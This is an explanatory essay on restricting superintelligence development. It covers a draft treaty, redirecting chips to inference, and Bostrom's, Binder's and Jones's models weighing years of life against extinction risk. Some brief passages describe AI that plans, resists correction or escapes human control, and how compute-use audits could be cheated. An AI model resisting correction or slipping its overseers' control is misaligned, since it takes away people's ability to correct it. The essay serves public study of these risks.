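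The research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard will stop people from using AI to develop weapons. It recommends combining several, including limits on access to the tools, screening of the materials needed for a weapon, and ways to detect misuse. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to help researchers develop medicines and to keep anyone from using AI to build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million.

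Narrow AI can be dangerous, but a model that only writes DNA sequences is unlikely to take control from people because it does not make plans or resist correction. A treaty against superintelligence can reasonably leave such models to other rules, though those rules also matter for human survival.

#### Existing models can become more capable

Engineers can get more out of a model without retraining it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes agent harnesses, programs such as Codex and Claude Code that break a large project into tasks a model can handle. A harness lets a model go beyond answering a question or summarising a document to writing software or preparing a whole presentation.

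Better harnesses, the software built around a model, would help people keep benefiting from existing models during a restriction, but could also make those models more dangerous. The draft treaty is unclear about whether they would be allowed. Its definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting and anything else that does not change a trained model, yet the drafters' notes say the research ban has to cover better algorithms for inference. If officials allowed better harnesses, both the benefits and the risks of existing models would keep growing, whereas under a ban AI tutors and research assistants would improve much less.

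The drafters also judged existing models in August 2025, when AI was less capable than it is now. They thought it was not obvious that people could use those models to bring superintelligence much closer. They warned that once AI could substantially automate AI research, governments would need to control how people use models as well as how they train them, and that monitoring such use might become impossible. AI agents already do much of OpenAI's research work, so a treaty signed today would probably need controls on use.

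Most students and doctors would notice little change, since a tutoring session looks nothing like AI research. Scientists might lose more, because the strongest coding agents are useful for both analysing experiments and improving AI. Governments could perhaps allow such agents only in supervised laboratories, or stop people from using them for certain tasks. Either rule would remove some benefits that a ban on new training would preserve.

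None of this refutes the Future of Life Institute's claim, which is only that most benefits do not need superintelligence. The treaty's drafters list the loss of beneficial AI capabilities among its drawbacks. But the longer governments wait to restrict AI, the harder it becomes to separate the benefits from the dangers, because more of the dangerous abilities will be in models that people already use.

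### Moving computers from research to users

Companies could also slow AI development by moving some of their chips from building stronger models to running existing ones. People would get more use out of AI now, and the next model would take longer to build.

Meta made a pledge of this kind in September 2026. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that committing the "significant majority of compute" to serving people, instead of to a race towards recursive self-improvement, was one of the best ways to develop AI safely (Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress*). Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called that race one of the riskiest routes to losing control of powerful models.

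The phrase "significant majority" doesn't specify an exact share. Zuckerberg also thinks each company should make sure its own technology is safe, and has distanced Meta from calls for a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Meta plans to go beyond existing models. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg promises to give everyone superintelligence, including a tutor with the equivalent of a doctorate in every subject.

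Thayer, who wants AI developers to cure cancer by 2029, proposes a firmer version in Townhall. Each frontier developer would devote at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. Compliance would be checked by the outside evaluators that companies have agreed to admit. He cites an estimate that developers use less than 40% of their computing power for inference, but does not say who made it.

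Better estimates exist for two companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and inference in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Both estimates rely partly on press reports about the companies' finances.

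Redirecting even part of this would free a lot of capacity. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips. A quarter of that is 1.5 million, compared with the roughly 0.9 million that OpenAI used to serve around a billion users, if its even split held until the end of the year. Customers would probably use the extra capacity, since Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply.

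But the freed capacity might not go to science. Paying customers mostly want AI to help with their own work, so somebody would have to reserve a share for medical research. Thayer would do this through the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science. Several developers have committed computing power worth $2.4 billion to it. Even then, the extra computing power would speed up the search for drugs much more than it would speed up clinical trials.

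Promising a share of computing power also slows AI less than it seems to, because the total grows so fast. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. If a company cut research from half of its computing power to a quarter while its total quadrupled, it would still use twice as much computing power for research as before. To slow capability research reliably, a pledge would have to limit the amount of computing as well as the percentage.

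Auditors would also need to know which work counts as capabilities research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log everything their chips do and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. They would count any work that made AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. In their made-up example, a company without pacing uses 66% of its computing power to improve capabilities. With pacing, that falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

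The company in their example also trains its models on some of its customers' conversations, so some of what looks like serving customers also improves the next model. Dean and Larsen think that a basic version of their scheme would be too easy to cheat but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which would be enough to catch a company that claimed to spend 20% on capabilities but spent 50%.

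Patients and scientists would lose less under redirection than under the draft treaty. They would get more from existing models immediately, and companies would still develop stronger ones. But redirection would also reduce the danger less, because a company that keeps improving its models slowly may still build one it cannot control.

### Unaffected, delayed or out of reach

Under rules like those in the draft treaty, the benefits of AI fall into three groups.

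| Group | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | Drugs already in trials; AI-assisted breast screening; tutors based on existing models; small protein models; faster paperwork | No new general model is necessary |
| Delayed | Drugs that a stronger model would help researchers find sooner; large or original biological models; cheaper AI; some mathematical proofs | People could get there with existing tools, approval or more time |
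| Available only from the restricted systems | Cures for most major diseases within ten years; much longer lives for people who are already old; proofs beyond the reach of people and existing models | They would take AI far more capable than anything the treaty allows |

Fewer benefits would be unaffected if governments also had to limit how people use existing models. Under redirection, the unaffected benefits would probably grow, and most benefits that need stronger models would only be delayed.

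Nobody knows how many benefits depend on the restricted systems. Researchers might cure Alzheimer's disease with existing AI and another 20 years of laboratory work, or a cure might require superintelligence. The answer matters most to people with the highest hopes for AI, such as Bostrom and Amodei. Someone who mainly wants good tutors and better screening would lose little from a restriction.

How long the restriction lasts also matters. The drafters want theirs to continue until building superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. After that, people could have the remaining benefits too. But a cure that arrives in 30 years would be too late for an 80-year-old with heart disease.

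## Weighing years of life against the risk of catastrophe

The simplest way to compare the harm from delaying superintelligence with the harm from a catastrophe is to count deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of humanity. If superintelligence could prevent these deaths, a great many people who could have been saved would die with every year of delay. If it killed everyone, 8.3 billion people would die.

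### A first count

Suppose superintelligence would end death if it worked, and governments delay it by a year. About 62 million people who might have lived die during that year. The delay saves as many lives on average if safety researchers use the year to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.25%, because 0.75% of 8.3 billion people is 62 million. A one-month delay has to lower the risk by only 0.06 points to break even.

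This count depends on several assumptions:

- Superintelligence would prevent every death, including deaths from accidents and violence. If it prevented only half of them, the break-even point would be half as high.
- A year's delay would postpone this by a full year. The treatments need not be ready on the first day. If trials took ten years, a delay would still push the end of death back by a year, though different people would die. But if researchers made progress with existing tools during the delay, patients would lose less than a year.
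- A catastrophe would kill everyone.
- Nothing else would change during the delay. Existing AI would neither lower the death rate nor help anyone start a war or a pandemic.
- Only people who are alive now count.
- Each life counts equally, however many years the person has left.

The last assumption is nearly right if superintelligence would give everyone centuries of healthy life, because a rescued 85-year-old would then gain about as much as a rescued child. If AI would give dying patients only ten more years, the assumption is badly wrong. Extinction would take 40 years from the average person, four times what each patient would gain, so the break-even point would fall to about 0.19 points.

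The count also slightly overstates the lives lost by waiting, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in a failed launch anyway. If the risk is 50%, launching immediately would save only half of them on average, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk by just under 0.4 percentage points.

Kelsey Piper wrote about these costs in the 2023 essay *The costs of caution*, during the first debates over a pause. Piper pointed out that five million families a year bury a child under five, and that AI might replace tens of thousands of medical researchers with hundreds of millions of better ones. Faster AI might also have been the best chance for Piper's grandparents, who were in their nineties, to live more than a few more years. Piper still wanted AI to slow down, because humanity could never recover from the worst outcome. The essay has no formula for how large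 the risk must be to justify the deaths from delay, but later work tries to supply one.

### Launch now or never

Bostrom's February 2026 paper counts years of life instead of deaths. It first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it.

Bostrom estimates that without superintelligence, the average person would live 40 more years. He subtracts the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounds the result. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Someone who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average.

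If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97%. The reason is simple. The prize is 35 times as large as the stake, so a chance of slightly more than one in 35 of winning it is enough.

The threshold is much lower if the benefit is smaller. If superintelligence cured many diseases but did not stop ageing, and people gained only 20 years of life, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the risk of catastrophe was below a third.

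| Average years left after a successful launch | Gain | Highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1 year | 2.4% |
| 45 | 5 years | 11% |
| 60 | 20 years | 33% |
| 100 | 60 years | 60% |
| 1,400 | 1,360 years | 97% |

Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% would therefore prefer launching to never launching only if they expected it to add more than about four and a half years of life. That would be a large gain for medicine, but it is far less than 1,360 years.

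The 97% figure drew a lot of criticism. Bostrom replied that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading, and that the model shows only that average life expectancy would rise under the given assumptions. Framing the choice as launching superintelligence or never launching it is also a problem, because few people who want a restriction want superintelligence never to exist, and even Yudkowsky and Soares don't. Comparing launching now with launching later is more useful.

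### How long to wait

Bostrom's second model allows for a delay. Every year, safety work makes a launch less dangerous, but some people die before it happens. The model has five quantities:

- m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch. A life expectancy of 40 years gives 1/40, or 2.5%.
- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400.
- p₀ is the risk of extinction if the launch happened today.
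- g is the fraction by which that risk falls each year. If p₀ is 50% and g is 10%, the risk is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.
- r is the same rate of improvement in a form that suits continuous time, r = −ln(1 − g). When g is 10%, r is about 0.105.

If the launch happens after t years, the average person can expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years from now. The first term is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

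To find the best moment, consider the effect of waiting slightly longer. The extra time makes the launch safer, but it also gives people more time to die first. At the start of a long wait the first effect is larger, and it shrinks as the remaining risk does. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

and the time it takes to get there is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

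If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the risk is already low enough and the best choice is to launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the top of the fraction is 0.025 − 0.0007, or about 0.0243, and the bottom is 0.025 + 0.105, or about 0.130. The launch should therefore happen when the risk reaches about 19%, which takes 9.4 years. By then, according to the model, 21% of the people alive today would have died, but average life expectancy would be about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

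| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

(One figure in Bostrom's own table is wrong. If the starting risk is 95% and falls by 1% a year, the wait should be 31.4 years, where he has 14.3. A reader who rebuilt the model spotted the mistake.)

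The wait is shorter when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. When the risk falls by 1% a year, a year of waiting lowers a 50% risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die, so there is little reason to wait. When it falls by 90% a year, the launch becomes very safe within two years, and no further wait is needed. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year.

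A short wait can therefore mean launching at a risk of about 1%, if progress is fast, or at 50%, if progress is slow and people have given up on making the AI much safer. Anyone who cites the model to argue for speed should say which of these they expect.

Missing the best launch date by a few years also changes life expectancy little. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the ideal wait is eight months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,121 years. Waiting five years gives 1,094, just over 2% less, and lowers the chance of extinction at launch from 19% to 12%. So even someone who accepts every number in the model has only a weak reason to object to a delay of a few years, and a small consideration outside the model could decide the matter.

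### The earlier model behind it

Bostrom credits several earlier models, including Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021). Binder asked when humanity as a whole should launch superintelligence if it also faces other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Waiting makes the launch safer but leaves people exposed to those threats for longer. In the model, the best time to launch is when the chance of success is growing by the same percentage each year as the other threats are reducing humanity's chance of surviving.

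This leads to almost the same formula. If other threats carry a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, and safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year, humanity should launch when the risk from AI has fallen to about 1%. Bostrom's model gives 19% for the same rate of safety progress. Most of the difference arises because Binder used the yearly chance that humanity dies out, while Bostrom uses the yearly chance that a person dies, which is 25 times as large in this example.

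Binder warned that leaders who care mainly about their own survival, or their government's, will accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. Publishing a new safety technique could then do harm if it made a launch just safe enough to tempt them but still too dangerous for everyone else.

In a 2024 model that Bostrom also summarises, Jones examines how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly additional gains become less valuable to people. The risk worth taking rises sharply if the AI also lowers death rates, because even rich people value longer life highly.

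### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

The basic timing model values a year of life in the 34th century the same as a year that starts tomorrow. It also assumes that life after a launch is longer than life now but no better, and that 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one after another.

Discounting means giving less weight to benefits the later they come. Bostrom considers only pure time preference, which is caring less about the future simply because it is further away. With a yearly discount rate of ρ, people should launch once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r). This threshold is lower than it would be without discounting, so they should wait for a safer launch.

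Discounting has a large effect because most of the years to be gained lie far in the future. At a discount rate of 3%, the 1,400 years of life expected after a successful launch are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years expected without a launch are worth about 18. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching therefore falls from 97% to 44%. In the timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting justifies a wait of 29 years, where before there was no reason to wait.

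A better quality of life after launch, by contrast, is a reason to launch sooner. If each year after a launch is twice as good as a year now, a successful launch is worth twice as much. But with a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, nobody should launch at a risk above about 34%, even for an infinitely good future. Once the future is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters, and launching while the risk is high lowers that chance.

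Discounting can even speed up a launch if life afterwards would be much better. For the 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3 if life stays as good as it is now. If life becomes ten times as good, the same rate shortens the wait from 9.1 years to 4.1, because impatient people do not want to put off the improvement.

Risk aversion favours a longer wait. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. An extra ten years probably matters more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. He represents this with the utility function u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), where x is the number of years, adjusted for quality and discounted, and a higher γ means more caution. His main value for γ, 0.26, is typical of estimates in health economics. At that value,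 someone with 40 years left would accept the coin toss only if heads gave them at least about 102 years.

These estimates deal with ordinary lifespans, so they may be a poor guide to how people would value many centuries. The answer also depends heavily on γ. If γ is 1 or more, no number of extra years would make up for any chance of dying immediately. That can't be how most people think, since they accept a small risk of death whenever they cross a road, but it does show that the acceptable risk in the model is so high partly because γ is modest.

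The table adds each change to the ones above it.

| Version of the model | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8 months | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
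| And risk aversion | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

These choices hardly matter when safety progress is fast, but when it is slow they can change the answer from launching immediately to waiting three decades. No experiment can reveal the right discount rate. Bostrom recommends against fixating on the exact numbers and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In later versions of the analysis, where safety improves in stages and researchers can test the system, he considers how people would use a delay.

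### The death rate

The model overestimates how many people would die during a short wait, because it uses a yearly death rate of 2.5% when the real rate is about 0.75%.

The difference comes from assuming a constant death rate. If people have 40 years left on average and the same chance of dying every year, that chance has to be one in 40. But deaths are concentrated in old age, and most people alive now are still fairly young. The model implies that 22% of people alive now will die in the next ten years, but the true figure is likely 7% or 8%.

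Using the real death rate in the formula makes the best waits longer, in some cases much longer. That rate will rise as today's population ages, so the table also includes a rate of 1%.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Wait at a 2.5% death rate | Wait at 1% | Wait at 0.75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8 months | 8.6 years | 11.4 years |
| 50%, falling 1% | None | 7.6 years | 25.6 years |
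| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 17.3 years | 20.1 years |
| 50%, falling 50% | 3.9 years | 5.2 years | 5.7 years |

This correction needs no change in values. It still counts only people alive now, weights their years equally and gives survivors 1,400 years each. Yet for a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to roughly a decade, and the risk at launch drops from 19% to between 6% and 8%. Bostrom acknowledges that young and healthy people can wait longer than the old and the sick, but his main tables use one rate for everybody, so they make a hurried launch look better for the world's population than it is.

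### The 1,400-year life

Several readers thought 1,400 years was arbitrary. One objected that a million or a billion years would have favoured an immediate launch in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had chosen the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high, because some opponents of AI had suggested otherwise. He added that even a lifespan of a billion years would not make his later models, which include discounting and risk aversion, favour an immediate launch in nearly every case.

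He could have made a stronger claim, because the objection fails even in the basic timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, raising the lifespan from 1,400 years to a million shortens the wait from 9.4 years to 9.1. People who could gain a million years still want to maximise their chance of getting them.

Assuming a much shorter lifespan after launch has a larger effect. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. If a successful launch gives people 60 more years of life instead of 1,400, the best wait grows from eight months to almost 11 years. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait grows to more than 19 years. The case for launching soon therefore depends on superintelligence stopping or nearly stopping ageing. Cures for cancer and heart disease would save many people, but most of them are old and would soon die of something else.

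Nobody knows whether ageing can be stopped in people who are already old. Bostrom calls his figure conservative because it leaves out further progress against accidents, infections and suicide, and stranger possibilities such as copying minds onto computers. That is fair if superintelligence can do what he expects, but leaving these out doesn't reduce the doubt about whether it can.

The time it takes to test and deliver treatments matters little to the choice of launch date. If death rates did not fall until ten years after a successful launch, the wait before launch would grow from eight months to nine. Patients would wait those ten years whenever the launch happened, so this delay gives little reason to launch later.

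Access to the treatments matters more. The model assumes everybody gets them, but one reader suggested that only a few thousand billionaires might. If 10% of people gained 1,400 years and the rest gained nothing, the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97% to 77%. If only 1% gained them, it would fall to 25%. Even these figures overstate the case for launching, because they are averages, and in the second case 99% of people would be risking their lives for somebody else's benefit.

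### Fates worse than death

The worst outcome in the model is that everybody dies. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, a commenter, cousin_it, argued that permanent servitude under the few people whom AI obeys would be worse, and that the model leaves it out. Cousin_it thinks this outcome is becoming more likely and finds little in history to suggest that such people would be kind.

Another reader answered that machines able to do all the work would remove the economic reason for servitude. Cousin_it replied that economics was beside the point, because powerful people often want to feel socially dominant. A third reader defended the model, guessing that Bostrom had excluded such outcomes along with more exotic considerations, such as simulations and aliens. But people already suffer fates worse than death, and medicine that can keep a free person alive for 1,400 years can do the same for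 a prisoner.

To add this outcome to the choice between now and never, let s be the chance of a future that lasts as long as the good one, but in which each year is as bad as a year in the good future would be good. Launching is then better than never launching only if x + 2s is below 97%, so each percentage point of this risk counts as much as two points of extinction risk. If each year were ten times as bad as a good year would be good, each point would count as much as eleven points of extinction risk, and a 9% chance of this future would rule out even a launch that had no chance of killing anyone.

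Nobody has a good estimate of s, or of how bad such a future would be. But leaving s out is the same as setting it to zero, the value that most favours an early launch.

The model also errs in the other direction, because it counts only extinction and not permanent loss of human control. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, so he argues that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misalignment, possibly as high as 100% on the assumptions of his simplest model. This argument holds only if the survivors would have good lives under a system that nobody could correct. Someone who considers permanent loss of control a disaster in itself would use the whole probability of catastrophe in the formula, including loss of control, which makes the best wait longer.

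### Medicine without superintelligence

Bostrom replies to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book with "If nobody builds it, everyone dies." This is true in the long run if nothing else can stop ageing. But if doctors could extend lives by other means, more people alive now could survive until a safer launch.

If ordinary medical progress, perhaps with help from existing AI, raised average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the best wait in the basic model would be longer. With risk falling by 10% a year, it would grow from eight months to 6.6 years for a starting risk of 20%, and from 9.4 years to 15.3 years for a starting risk of 50%.

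Bostrom accepts that the expectation of longer lives could justify a longer wait. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years' time, because waiting that long would be no deadlier than waiting less than ten years is now. A credible prospect of an anti-ageing treatment would be enough, even before the treatment existed, since people would already expect to live longer.

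One reader complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the likelihood of a breakthrough in longevity medicine. The complaint is justified, because although he tests what would happen if death rates fell, his main results assume that they stay the same until superintelligence is launched. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, but he gave no estimate. He regards this possibility as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible, when the AI available for medical research would be stronger.

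A restriction's effect on medicine therefore matters in two ways. Letting researchers keep using narrow AI and existing models saves some patients directly. It also reduces the harm done by waiting, which makes a longer restriction easier to justify. If a ban stopped medical AI as well, the harm from waiting would grow every year.

### Preserving the dying

A reader, quetzal_rainbow, pointed out that Bostrom's own argument supports preserving the dying, as Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. If a small chance of living 1,400 years justifies a large risk of death, it also justifies cryonics, or freezing people after they die. The person has already died, so a failed attempt costs only money, and nobody else has to share the risk.

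Preservation would also change the best launch date. If half of the people who died during a delay could later be revived, the delay would permanently kill only half as many. In the formula, this has about the same effect as halving the death rate, so the best wait would again increase from eight months to about 6.6 years.

Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile for people alive today. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that the technology has been good enough for decades. He sees the obstacles as social. Almost nobody signs up, and people dislike the idea of dropping out of their lives and waking up among strangers.

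Cryonics is currently a poor substitute for faster AI development. Even if it works, it cannot save many of the 62 million people who will die in the next year. Governments could change that by paying for cryonics, which would probably cost much less than an AI catastrophe, but patients would still have to want it, and organisations would have to keep them frozen for as long as the delay lasted. An extinction-level catastrophe would kill the frozen patients along with everyone else.

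In the same reply, Bostrom added that a large nuclear war, a severe engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order could kill many existing people while they waited for AI, even if humanity later recovered. These dangers raise the death rate in the formula and so shorten the best wait. An added risk of 0.5% a year, on top of the real death rate of 0.75%, would cut the wait in the 20% example from 11.4 years to 6.6. If people could somehow become safe from both ordinary death and collective disaster, he thinks it would be in their own interest to develop AI much more slowly and cautiously.

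## Whose interests count and how much risk the gains justify

Bostrom's estimates of life expectancy cover only people alive now. Extinction would also prevent future people from being born, and philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss. On a person-affecting view, only people who exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, have interests that count. If humanity dies out in 2030, a child who would have been born in 2040 loses nothing, because that child never exists. On an impersonal view, the good life that child would have had also counts, as do the lives of all later generations.

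Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about when to build it. Suppose superintelligence would end ageing if it worked, and the risk that it causes extinction is 10% if it is built today, 5% if it is built in ten years and 1% if it is built in 50. Without it, about 7.5% of the people alive now will die in the next ten years, and suppose half will die in the next 50.

| Launch | Chance that a person alive today benefits | Chance that humanity survives |
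|---|---|---|
| Now | 90% | 90% |
| In 10 years | 88% | 95% |
| In 50 years | 50% | 99% |

Someone who counts only people alive today should launch now. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity has a future should wait 50 years.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom set out the impersonal case in a 2003 essay, *Astronomical Waste*. He imagined people eventually settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. If it has roughly 10^13 stars and ten billion people could live around each, 10^23 people could be alive at once. Each century of delay would then prevent about 10^23 lives. Bostrom put this at roughly a hundred trillion lives a second, though dividing exactly gives about 30 trillion. If computers could run human minds, the figure would rise to about 10^29 lives a second.

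Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1% of it, while extinction wastes all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, and a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. In the simple count of deaths among people alive now, a one-year delay had to lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile.

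The conclusion holds even if humanity never settles other galaxies. If humanity had only 10,000 good years ahead, reducing the risk by one percentage point would still be worth a century's delay.

It does depend on humanity surviving the wait. Suppose nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other threats carried a 0.2% risk of extinction every year until a successful launch ended them. In the example above, humanity's chance of surviving would then be 90% with an immediate launch, 93% with a ten-year wait and just under 90% with a 50-year wait. Even someone who cared only about humanity's future should choose the ten-year wait.

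The argument also does not support a permanent ban. If people never developed the technology, they would lose nearly all of the future Bostrom described, just as they would if they died out.

Bostrom's two papers seem to reach opposite conclusions because he counts different people's interests in each. He had noticed the difference by 2003, when he wrote that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept only a modified version of his conclusion. People alive now can benefit from a technology only if it arrives in their lifetimes, so they have a reason to want speed as well as safety. In his 2026 paper, he works out how much speed they should want. He originally planned to include the impersonal analysis, but set it aside to keep the paper from growing and says he might never write it.

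### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Economists approach the question by asking how people trade money against the risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applies this approach to an imagined society with an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year it runs. The society chooses how long to run the AI, then switches it off and keeps the gains forever.

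Running it a little longer is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the society should stop when v reaches 10. It eventually will, because richer people have more to lose by dying and less use for extra money.

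How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones represents this with γ, as Bostrom did for extra years of life. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves people's lives by the same amount. They should then stop only after 40 years, when they are 55 times as rich and have taken a total extinction risk of 33%. When γ is 2, each doubling improves their lives half as much as the one before. They should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. When γ is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, having taken a 2% risk.

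If the yearly risk is 2%, the stopping point is v = 5. Americans are already past it, so they should never switch the AI on, for any of these values of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's second model, the society gambles once on an AI that either kills everyone at once or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. In a more extreme version, success makes everyone infinitely rich. Jones then adds the possibility that AI cuts the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

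| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2, even infinite wealth is worth little, because money can improve a person's life only up to a ceiling. If an average American's life now scores 6, the ceiling is 7. Reaching the ceiling immediately would justify a risk of at most one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk is only 7%.

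The model puts no such ceiling on the value of extra years of life. Jones gives later years less weight because people may die before reaching them, at a rate of 1% a year, and also applies a discount rate of 1%. Halving the death rate lowers the combined rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. That justifies a risk of about 25%, even if nobody gets richer. People who are cautious about money should therefore reject a large gamble for economic growth but might accept one for medicine.

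Giving the future more weight can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. With a much lower discount rate and a γ of 2, the acceptable risk for infinite wealth alone falls from 7% to 3%, because more is at stake. If AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because Jones counts future generations, who would all live longer too.

The apparent contradiction with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones and Bostrom consider different choices. In Jones's model, society either uses the AI or never does, so refusing it denies every later generation the longer lives. In Bostrom's essay, people who wait get the same benefits later. Jones accepts that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk, and that his limits apply once it cannot. The limits are therefore a much better argument against a permanent halt than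 against a pause.

Jones also assumes that the benefits arrive as soon as people take the risk, but he doubts this in later work. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth speeds up only after AI has automated nearly every step of production, because the remaining steps hold back the rest. Harm can come sooner, because someone can do enormous damage by using AI to attack one vital part of the economy, such as the financial system. If he is right, people would face much of the danger before they got most of the gains, which is a reason to accept less risk than the table suggests.

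### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates what it would be worth paying to make advanced AI safer if somebody is going to build it anyway. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year.

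In Jones's main case, the risk of extinction is 1%, and it comes once, in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, Americans should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

Nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% (more than $310 billion a year for the US) in about two thirds of the simulations, and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In a Stanford business school article (Gilson, 2026), Jones said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

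These figures count only people alive today. If Americans also cared about one future generation as large as the present one, the best amount to spend on safety in the main case would rise from 15.8% to 29.5%. So under both ethical views, governments should spend a lot on safety, and only the amount differs.

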